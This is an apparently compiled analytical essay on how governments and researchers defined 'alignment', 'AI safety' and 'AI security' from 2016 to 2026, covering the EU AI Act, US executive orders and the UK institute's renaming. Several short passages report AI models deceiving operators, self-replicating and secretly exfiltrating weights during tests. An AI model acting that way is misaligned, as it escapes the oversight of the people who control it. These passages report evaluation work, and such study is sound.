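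The EU AI Act doesn't mandate an alignment audit. Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 114* describes obligations to identify and mitigate systemic risks and to perform "the necessary model evaluations". Jha and colleagues also quote the Act's phrase "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", but this comes from the rule for deciding which models have capabilities high enough to count as a systemic risk, and therefore which companies the stricter duties apply to. Their two examples, bias and self-replication, are separate entries in Recital 110, so an auditor who read the whole recital would not confuse them.

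A defender of the Act could also reply that a recital is the wrong place to look for test instructions, because it explains a law's purpose and more technical documents supply the methods. The Code already supplies some of those methods. It requires evaluation teams to have expertise in the particular risk they are testing, and it suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Formal European standards are meant to replace the Code eventually.

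That reply answers most of the criticism, but not all of it. An auditor who has to report on "misalignment with human values" still doesn't know which values count, beyond fundamental rights, or how much misalignment is too much. Companies that don't sign the Code have to show by other means that they comply, and the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's, so the same gaps affect them too.

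Replacing "alignment" with "loss of control" would help only partly. That term appears in the Code, a California law and a US Senate bill, but officials have no shared, usable understanding of what it means, as Apollo Research complains in *All Governances Papers*. Apollo tests AI models for such dangers and has published its own classification.

Better definitions also can't show whether a test has worked, because even a perfect definition wouldn't let an auditor read a model's aims directly. *Alignment vs. Safety* calls this the problem of assurance and suggests that it may be much harder than alignment itself. The essay argues that when a company calls a model aligned, the company means that the model seems aligned to its developers.

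### Value alignment in public administration

Outside the EU's rules, official and semi-official documents often use "value alignment" to mean ethics in general. The US research plan of 2016 had used the term more narrowly, for keeping a self-improving machine to its intended values. The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) describes it as keeping the conduct and effects of AI systems in line with human rights, social norms and what people value or consider ethical. The Forum, which brings together business and political leaders, cannot make rules, but its papers circulate among people who can.

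This is almost purely social judiciousness. One of the paper's examples is a hospital system that recommends treatments. It should protect privacy, treat groups of patients fairly and leave the final decision to the doctor. It should also respect patients' autonomy, which in some cultures means giving the patient all the information and in others involving the family. The same software could therefore be aligned in one hospital and misaligned in another.

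The paper mainly demands a procedure in which people translate values into norms, build the norms into the system and verify the result, with the whole process "explicit and auditable". This would give an auditor plenty of documentation to examine, but no standard for deciding whether a system passes. The paper acknowledges this gap when it asks what level of bias would be acceptable for certifying a system as fair, and leaves the answer to "societal agreement".

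The categories are also inconsistent. The introduction contrasts human values with operational attributes and lists transparency among the attributes, but a few paragraphs later it includes transparency in the core values. AI takeover, which was the whole subject for researchers such as Soares and Fallenstein, appears only in a passing remark that people stay responsible even as systems become more intelligent than humans "and control becomes an issue".

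*Mapping AI value alignment practices*, a Canadian brief from 2026, applies the idea to the civil service. Adegboyega Ojo of Carleton University led the project, and Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council published the brief, which is not government policy. It defines value alignment as ensuring that AI systems "operate in line with human intentions and values", which combines two of the three meanings. The values it discusses include equity and accountability, but also effectiveness and reliability, so frequent crashes in a benefits program would presumably count as an alignment problem.

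It suggests that departments publish "value scorecards" with targets and known limitations, that outside auditors check them periodically, and that the government require value alignment in all its digital projects. The researchers found that surveys were the most common way to learn which values the public shares, but report that experts would prefer discussions in which people confront the trade-offs. They also found that hardly anyone had listed sustainability as a value, so a department that took its values from the existing literature would leave out the environment without deciding to.

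This arguably dilutes a technical term, and people who fear a takeover have reason to regret it, because a government could adopt every recommendation without addressing their concern. But better engineering doesn't settle whose values a system should follow. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) compares an AI system to an agent acting for a "principal", as a manager acts for shareholders. Misalignment can arise because the objective is wrong, because the principal can't see what the agent is doing, or because several principals want different things. In the last case, no improvement to the objective will make them agree. LaCroix concludes that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that, and that institutions have to answer it.

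### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order determines whose values a model may follow if a federal agency is to buy it, but it does not use the word "alignment", which a Senate forum in 2023 had linked with doomsday scenarios.

Agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. New contracts must include both principles. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract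 and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

Truth-seeking mostly falls under task reliability. Neutrality falls under social judiciousness, because its standard comes from outside the task. Jha and colleagues list complaints about "woke biases" in that category, along with worries that models express opinions at odds with those of the wider population. Critics of AI on the left and the right use "alignment" in the same sense but with different values in mind.

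The order first justifies the policy with examples, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. It says that the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers can buy, but has a duty not to spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, defended the order to the Associated Press, saying that it neither demands nor forbids any particular output.

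Critics thought the pressure would work anyway. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, told the same agency that companies would censor themselves to keep their contracts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned that the order would discourage developers from correcting biases that models pick up from their training data.

The most serious difficulty is the order's idea of neutrality. The order names one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. People disagree about whether those concepts describe the world accurately, so a developer can't be neutral about them just by sticking to the facts. The word "intentionally" also narrows the ban on encoding judgments. The ban doesn't seem to cover a slant that a model absorbed from the internet by accident, though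 a user would notice no difference.

A company that sells in both markets also has to satisfy the EU's Code, which lists discriminatory bias as a source of risk. Training a model to correct for such bias could look like a safeguard to EU officials and like ideology to US officials. The two positions partly overlap, since the order also objects to discrimination by race or sex, but much would depend on who interpreted them.

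In practice, the two governments ask for similar documents. The order lets vendors show their ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The budget office's guidance of December 2025 relied largely on documentation and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Chan's brief on the European rules warns that versions of the same model can have different system prompts, which matters to American buyers too. The system prompt for the chat version of xAI's Grok 4 included an instruction to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain political questions, but the prompt for the version that other companies build into their software did not. An agency that read the chat version's prompt and bought the other version would have checked the wrong document.

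## How did "AI safety" widen between 2016 and 2024?

"Alignment" acquired several meanings as it entered official documents, while "AI safety" mostly came to cover more subjects. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues limited their paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to accidents and left subjects such as privacy and fairness to other researchers. Their definition of an accident would exclude a criminal's use of a chatbot to write a convincing scam email, because the chatbot did what the criminal wanted. By May 2024, a committee advising the White House counted scam emails, discrimination and help with nuclear weapons as AI safety issues.

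### Official definitions in 2023 and 2024

NIST, the US standards agency, still defined safety narrowly in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (January 2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* lists safety as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, separate from privacy and fairness. NIST took its definition of safety from an international standard. A safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment" under defined conditions. A lending program that turns down applicants because of their race is unfair in NIST's terms, but not necessarily unsafe.

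Separate words for these characteristics are useful because improving one can worsen another. If an organisation called them all "safety", it would have to describe the same change as making the system both safer and less safe. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce, which may make it less fair.

English-language news coverage of AI safety rose sharply shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a news database chart described in Making Science Public's blog post *AI safety* (2024). The British government under Rishi Sunak then organised the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said that "AI safety" was "not an established term" and urged the government to aim for a broad definition.

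The UK government widened the term on paper in its 2023 briefing *AI Safety Summit*. Officials acknowledged that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition and suggested "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect one person or the whole world. This definition covers scam emails and racist lending programs as well as a robot that breaks a vase.

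The summit's agenda was much narrower than this definition. Officials limited it mainly to the risks that people would misuse "frontier AI" (the most capable general-purpose models), for instance in a biological attack, or lose control of it. They thought existing national and international efforts could better address misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. The chair's statement, which the UK government also published, records some discussion of wider effects on society, but participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

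*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, uses "safety" in a sense closer to NIST's. It includes safety in a long list of issues that need attention, alongside human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy. It then says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, and names misuse and problems of control.

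On the second day of the summit, the government launched the AI Safety Institute with a wider remit than the summit's. According to the press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Two days earlier, officials had described bias as a subject for other forums. The reason may be practical, since about 100 people meeting for two days need a shorter agenda than a permanent institute does.

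The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives four areas for early testing:

- Dual-use capabilities, such as help that a model could give to someone planning a cyberattack or seeking a chemical weapon.
- Societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.
- System safety and security, which is about whether a model's safeguards withstand people who try to break them.
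- Loss of control, for example through a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

So "safety" was the name of the whole subject and part of the name of one area within it. The AI Safety Institute's remit covered a wide range of harms but a narrow range of systems, because it was to focus on the most advanced AI. A simple, ten-year-old hiring program that discriminates causes one of the listed harms, but the institute would have had little reason to test it. On its first anniversary, the institute gave cyberattacks, resistance to human control and the manipulation of populations as examples of risks to measure. The examples did not include bias, although a few examples don't prove that the institute had dropped it.

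American advisers wanted a broader definition of AI safety. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), whose members came from companies, universities, unions and civil society groups, met on 5 March 2024 mainly to "examine the concept of 'AI safety'" (NAIAC agenda, 2024). Its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), published in May, states that "AI safety is expansive." The committee applied the term to both weak and powerful systems, and to known harms such as discrimination as well as possible chemical, biological or nuclear catastrophes.

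The committee also held that a system can be unsafe even if nothing is wrong with it. Software used in targeted warfare might make no technical error, yet leave its operators too detached to consider the consequences of their actions. Poor design, which was part of the 2016 definition of an accident, is no longer required for a system to count as unsafe.

In support, NAIAC cited engineering disasters such as the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge and the Chernobyl accident, in which organisations failed as well as equipment. These are good reasons to look at a wide range of causes, but they don't show that safety should cover a wide range of harms. Both disasters killed people, and safety engineers have always tried to prevent deaths. The committee's example of self-driving cars that fail to recognise pedestrians with darker skin doesn't show this either. It involves bias, but such cars would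 be unsafe even under NIST's narrow definition.

The committee recommended its expansive view of AI safety to the new US AI Safety Institute. The institute was part of NIST, whose own framework contained a different definition.

### Safety as a case of concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains the widening with an idea from psychology. Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual spread of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression among children toward someone less powerful. The concept later spread to milder cases, such as a single unkind act, and to new kinds of cases, such as adults shunning a colleague or people threatening each other online. Haslam calls the first kind of spread vertical creep and the second horizontal creep.

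Fearnley and Habli argue that safety has done the same. They start from the definition used in safety science, the discipline behind safety standards for cars and industrial electronics. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. How much risk is acceptable depends on the industry and the use, and is partly a value judgement. Harm to health mostly means death, physical injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

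Compared with this baseline, "AI safety" has widened to include systemic injustice, such as discriminatory hiring and damage to democracy, and existential risk from future systems. It also covers less severe harms, such as anxiety, low mood and dependence on chatbots, and some researchers now want safety tests to score a model's effect on users' emotional wellbeing.

Fearnley and Habli think the technology caused much of this widening. Nuclear plant engineers could work with a largely closed system that failed in well-understood ways. A chatbot talks to huge numbers of people about almost anything and adapts to each of them, so it can cause harms that older standards did not need to cover.

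Their case is stronger for the spread to milder harms and to injustice than for the spread to existential risk. They don't count how often people used each meaning, or when. They acknowledge in a footnote that they compare two fields as well as two periods, which affects the order of events. Existential risk is a late addition if the history starts with car standards. Within AI research, though, MIRI was writing about it in 2014, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety", which would make bias the later addition.

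Human extinction would also be a harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk covers more than death, because people might survive and still lose the ability to direct their own future. That seems to be a new kind of harm, but it is only part of what people mean by "existential risk".

The old meaning of "AI safety" also survived, though the word "creep" may suggest that it disappeared. NIST published the engineers' definition about nine months before Bletchley, and its framework kept that definition while the wider one spread. The result is therefore closer to polysemy, in which one term has two related meanings, than to a simple expansion.

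Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the change. People who consider many harms together are more likely to notice how those harms interact. Engineers who write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, now have to specify which harms they mean, because readers can no longer tell from the word "safety" alone.

Widening the term has overloaded the discipline and caused quarrels within it. Some researchers who work on safe AI don't want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, the movements closest to the study of existential risk, while others object to treating social justice as part of safety. Fearnley and Habli also mention "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety, which is easier when safety includes many other good qualities.

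As an example of the objections, they quote John Tasioulas, who directed an Oxford institute for AI ethics and complained that the Bletchley Declaration had stretched safety to include human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". His general worry is reasonable, but the Declaration is a poor example of it. It lists human rights next to safety and mentions the development goals as something AI could help achieve. The impression that all of these counted as safety probably came more from the summit's name than from the text.

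### The case for the wide meaning

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that the narrow use is the distortion. They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, so their argument doesn't depend on which meaning came first. They propose that a good concept should explain what the field's main research projects have in common and help to reduce harm. They argue that their own definition, research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, best meets both criteria.

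On the first count, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such things, so a definition that covers only the bomb instructions would separate two effects of the same cause. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because engineering methods cannot answer some of its central questions, such as whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.

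To argue the second point, they compare imaginary research communities. One chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Another considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, so it rules out some useful projects from the start. It also rewards papers for how they are framed. If two papers reported similar experiments, only the one that mentioned future systems would count as safety research.

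This comparison assumes much of what it is meant to show. If the first community always picks the projects that prevent the most harm, any restriction makes things worse. Real funding bodies have limited time and answer to politicians, and a wide definition doesn't make them choose well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that catastrophic risks would lose out. They reply that these risks would lose only their automatic priority and would still come first if working on them prevented more harm, though they doubt that it would. But this reply also works only if someone ranks the projects on their merits.

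Their definition still leaves out compensation and justice for people AI has already harmed, research on using AI to improve people's lives, and questions about who may legitimately hold power.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Fearnley and Habli describe how usage changed and decline to call the change progress or regress, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend a usage. The term could have widened and its wider meaning could still be the best one.

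The main disagreement is over how far to separate safety from related subjects. Fearnley and Habli think some distinction between safety, ethics and governance may be worth keeping, because it helps to settle who is responsible for what and which methods suit which problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and want the same conferences to cover both subjects. They also fear safetywashing, but blame the narrow meaning for it, since a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of what it sells now. Both kinds of abuse seem possible, so this risk isn't a strong reason to prefer either definition.

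Fearnley and Habli advise people to state which meaning they are using. This takes little effort and would help under either definition. In a separate paper, *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), Habli goes further, arguing that swift progress is unlikely without a shared understanding of what safe AI means.

### The dispute of 2024

Three days after the US advisory committee's meeting in March 2024, the news site Semafor published Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks to make fair loans with AI were different problems and needed different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also wanted people to be more precise, and to talk about deepfakes if that was what worried them.

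Someone who had attended the meeting worried that conservatives might come to see all of "safety" as "woke AI" if the term covered both preventing biological weapons, which was not a partisan issue, and content moderation, which was. This was already happening. Google's Gemini model had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Albergotti that the "confusion of terms benefits people obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

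Albergotti agreed with the critics. He compared the situation to making the US workplace safety agency also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. The comparison is a better argument against giving a single agency too many duties than against using a single word broadly. NIST's framework covers safety, privacy and fairness in one document but treats them as separate.

Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that safety had always been a broad term and that the British were the ones trying to narrow it. She said that US policy covered harms people were already suffering, such as damage to young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers, and that these concerns had some bipartisan support. In a 2023 article in *Science*, she and the philosopher Seth Lazar had argued that making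 advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

Nelson's history is only partly right. Companies' "trust and safety" teams had long dealt with a broad range of harms, but the best-known paper with "AI safety" in its title treated fairness and privacy as separate topics. She is right that the British institute concentrated on advanced systems, but its remit also included bias and discrimination.

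The worry behind her reply, that a narrow meaning leads people to neglect present harms, has better support. The NAIAC findings cite a survey in which 86% of generative AI evaluations looked at what a system could do, rather than how people interact with it or how it affects society. Capability tests can also reveal present harms, so work on those harms was not necessarily limited to the other 14%. The survey still suggests a gap that separate names would not have closed.

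Yudkowsky also suspected that people who worked on bias were trying to widen every term for preventing extinction in order to stop efforts to prevent it. He gave Albergotti no evidence for this, and his suspicion does not fit well with the committee that called safety "expansive". Its members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and it kept catastrophic risks on the list, although it described the evidence for them as largely speculative.

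The political warning is better supported. In 2025 the British government took "safety" out of its institute's name, and the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework. But the framework already kept fairness separate from safety, and this did not protect the framework. The administration objected to the work on bias itself, whatever it was called. A narrower meaning of "safety" might have kept some of that hostility from spreading to research on catastrophic risks, but it probably would not have protected the research on bias.

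## Why did governments replace "safety" with "security" in 2025?

In the first half of 2025, the British and American governments each removed the word "safety" from the name of an institute they had founded in 2023. Only Britain replaced it with "security", renaming its institute the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but "security" appeared in its list of duties and later in the title of a June 2026 executive order that invites companies to show the government some of their models early.

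### The speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley summit, that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". A summary by the law firm Mintz, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), lists his four priorities as American leadership in AI, light regulation, AI without ideological bias, and growth that benefits workers. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), his remark about "hand-wringing about safety" led one commentator to call the event the "Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit".

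Vance rejected the word "safety" more firmly than the subject. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion article, quotes him denying that "all concerns about safety go out the window". Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* includes his promise to stop authoritarian governments from stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. Those are also harms from AI, but he presented them as matters of national security.

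Some Republicans believed that "AI safety" was often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Kraus quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who in April 2025 accused a nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship "around race and gender". The belief had some basis, since the White House's advisory committee had counted discrimination as a safety issue in 2024. "Safety" also suggested regulation, especially the European kind that Vance criticised in Paris.

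President Trump's election can't be the whole explanation. Kraus points out that France joined Germany and Italy in late 2023, about a year before the election, to oppose the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Only 18 months earlier, France itself had proposed extending the Act to those models. During those 18 months, the French start-up Mistral raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company.

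### The British renaming

Three days after Vance spoke, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but also quoted Kyle's promise that the work "won't change". Ten days later, his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

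The institute's founding remit included bias and misinformation, so "always" is wrong as a description of its purpose. The word may still describe how the staff spent their time, since the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the same press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". If so, the government announced work on bias in 2023 that the institute never made a priority.

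The phrase "freedom of speech" is also odd, because the subject named in 2023 was misinformation. Critics of efforts against misinformation, particularly American conservatives, call those efforts attacks on free speech, so the announcement seems to have used the critics' name for the subject it dropped. Kyle didn't say that he was following Washington, but he chose to make the announcement in the week of Vance's speech, when Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

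Kyle gave two other reasons. He said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, but he offered no survey to support this. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he also said that the staff were scientists, not politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". This isn't a strong reason to avoid testing for discrimination, because Parliament has already defined discrimination in law, much as it has defined fraud, which the institute was about to start studying.

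The government dropped the subject that sceptics of AI safety had found most political, but it kept loss of control, which they had found most far-fetched. Anyone who read only the press release could have missed this, because its examples of risks were all things that people might do with AI, such as building chemical weapons or committing fraud. In Munich, however, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". In a letter of 24 February, he also told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that risks might come "from the models themselves" (Kyle (2025)).

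### What changed in the institute's work

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, its first under the new name, describes six areas of risk that can be compared with the plans of 2023.

| Subject | Plans of 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | One of four areas for early testing | Two areas, cyber misuse and dual-use science |
| Loss of control | One of the four areas | An area called autonomous systems, and later a grant programme for alignment |
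| Effects on society | One of the four areas | An area called societal resilience |
| Misinformation | An example of a social harm | Partly covered by human influence, an area that includes manipulation and deception |
| Bias and discrimination | Examples of effects on society | Not listed |
| Fraud and child abuse images | Not a separate area | A new team for criminal misuse |

The criminal misuse team was the clearest addition. In one test, its researchers asked several models a large set of questions, including how to run an embezzlement scheme without auditors noticing. A language model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers suggests that the developer has not trained the model well enough to refuse. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that these tests measured only whether a model complied with a single written request,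 so they didn't establish how much its answer would help a criminal.

Research on alignment continued and apparently grew. The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team* stated that no known technical methods would be reliable beyond artificial general intelligence. The team planned to sketch a safety case for each promising approach to find gaps in the argument. It hoped to turn many of these gaps into well-defined problems for specialists in established fields such as theoretical computer science.

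The institute also began funding outside alignment research. Its grant programme, the Alignment Project, had chosen 60 projects by February 2026 and had £27 million in total, including money from partner organisations, according to a post by the AI Security Institute (2026). The institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants how to stop AI systems that attempt actions threatening "our collective security" from carrying them out, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. This is close to what Jha and colleagues call takeover avoidance, but expressed in the language of national security.

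Tests for loss of control also continued. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on tests of self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. By November 2026 the institute's leaders were using "safety" and "security" together. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They added that there was no reliable evidence that "current AI safety and security techniques" would work on more capable systems.

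For most of the institute's work, then, only the name changed. The institute's remit for crime widened, while its work on bias narrowed, at least officially. This is why MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) could describe a "broadened role" while a critic in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* complained of a "far narrower set of concerns".

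Kyle told Parliament that other parts of his department were dealing with bias through a competition for technical solutions and work on AI assurance (checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly). He didn't say that either would examine the most advanced models before release, which was the institute's particular advantage.

Renaming the institute did not give it the power to demand access to models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three months later the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed that report and still used the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute.

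### The American centre

The US institute changed more than the British one. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that under President Biden, the US institute worked to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and a new list of duties in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

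Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", where the speech in Paris would lead one to expect "safety". In his next sentences he promised that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards". He evidently objected to what he thought the previous administration had done in the name of national security, not to using it as a test.

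The centre was to be industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American models with those of adversaries and look for hidden backdoors in the adversaries' models.

Discrimination, effects on society and loss of control are not on the list. The word "demonstrable" might allow some work on loss of control, because researchers can demonstrate that a model is able to copy itself or deceive its testers, although they can't demonstrate in advance that it would take over. Officials could probably use the list to justify studying the subject, but they could also easily leave it out.

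The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. So the same body tests American models for dangers and argues abroad for fewer rules on them. Those jobs don't necessarily conflict, but a foreign regulator might reasonably trust the centre's findings less.

People outside government disagreed about how much had changed. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a turn from public accountability and reducing long-term risks towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's page is more accurate about model testing, which continued, and Carvao's article is more accurate about the centre's purpose. In June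 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) published a draft bill that would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST, with the same initials as the existing centre.

### How early testing became official policy again

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. The White House then considered how the government should examine such models, and one adviser, Kevin Hassett, suggested licensing them like new medicines, as Mehta and Williams recount in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

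President Trump was due to sign a milder order on 21 May, but withdrew it after advisers and technology executives objected. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days.

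*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 60 days to set up a process for identifying "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA must develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold for concern. The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is covered. Developers can ask for a decision while they are still working on a model.

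If a model is covered, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners, who are supposed to use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important systems. The order treats a model like Mythos as both a threat and part of the defence. It also calls for CISA to help rural hospitals and community banks get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

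None of this binds developers, because the order describes the framework as voluntary and states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but under existing laws.

The order does not use the word "safety", and it treats only a narrow range of models as dangerous. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or one that deceived its developers, would not be covered if it was poor at hacking. The centre at NIST can test for biological risks under its own agreements, but the new process adds nothing to that work.

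Analysts disagreed about the order's importance. Mehta and Williams doubted that it would change what companies do, because CSIS listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had already agreed to let the centre test their models before public release. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren and Nguyen saw the order as the start of federal oversight by an administration that had resisted it. The law firm DWT (2026) also called it a notable turn, and wondered whether officials would use their period of access to extract concessions, which it called "soft mandates".

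CSIS has the better argument about current practice. DWT itself traces the centre's testing back to the Biden administration, so early testing had never really stopped. The order added the president's signature and a larger role for the security agencies. That could still matter later because the threshold is classified and, as DWT notes, the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

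Ferren thought the order might give defenders a short head start, but that finding flaws was often easier than getting them fixed. School districts and water treatment plants, for example, struggle to install repairs that already exist. Nguyen thought the hardest task was deciding what counts as a covered model, because a model that looks unremarkable on its own may become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. A narrow definition would miss dangerous systems, while a broad one would overload the few people able to test models.

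### Two things called "AI security"

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack. Kyle used this meaning in the UK Parliament's *The Government response to the Call for Views*, where he announced a code of practice on the cyber security of AI. The term can also mean protecting a country from threats that AI makes worse, which is mostly what he meant when he renamed the institute.

Lutnick's announcement uses "security" in two senses without separating them. The centre must improve "the security of AI systems" and evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security. A company could protect a model from theft and still threaten national security by selling it to customers who use it to hack into banks.

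Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that pursuing the second kind of security could damage the first. If the armed forces adopt advanced models to protect the country, they also acquire the models' weaknesses, and an adversary might extract sensitive training data. She worried that the British institute might examine such models superficially under "the banner of security" and approve them before they were ready.

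Loss of control fits neither meaning very well, because a model that pursues the wrong goal can cause harm without a human attacker. Kyle could include it in "security" only by treating the model as a possible adversary. Researchers at the institute sometimes do this, and one test in their research agenda checks whether an AI system can secretly copy out a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) while it completes a legitimate task. This is similar to a company testing for a disloyal employee. The comparison works less well for a model that causes harm because it has misunderstood its instructions.

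Some languages use one word for both "safety" and "security". Chinese uses *anquan* and German uses *Sicherheit*, although German engineers often borrow the English words when they need the difference. A literal translation into either language would not show the British institute's change of name.

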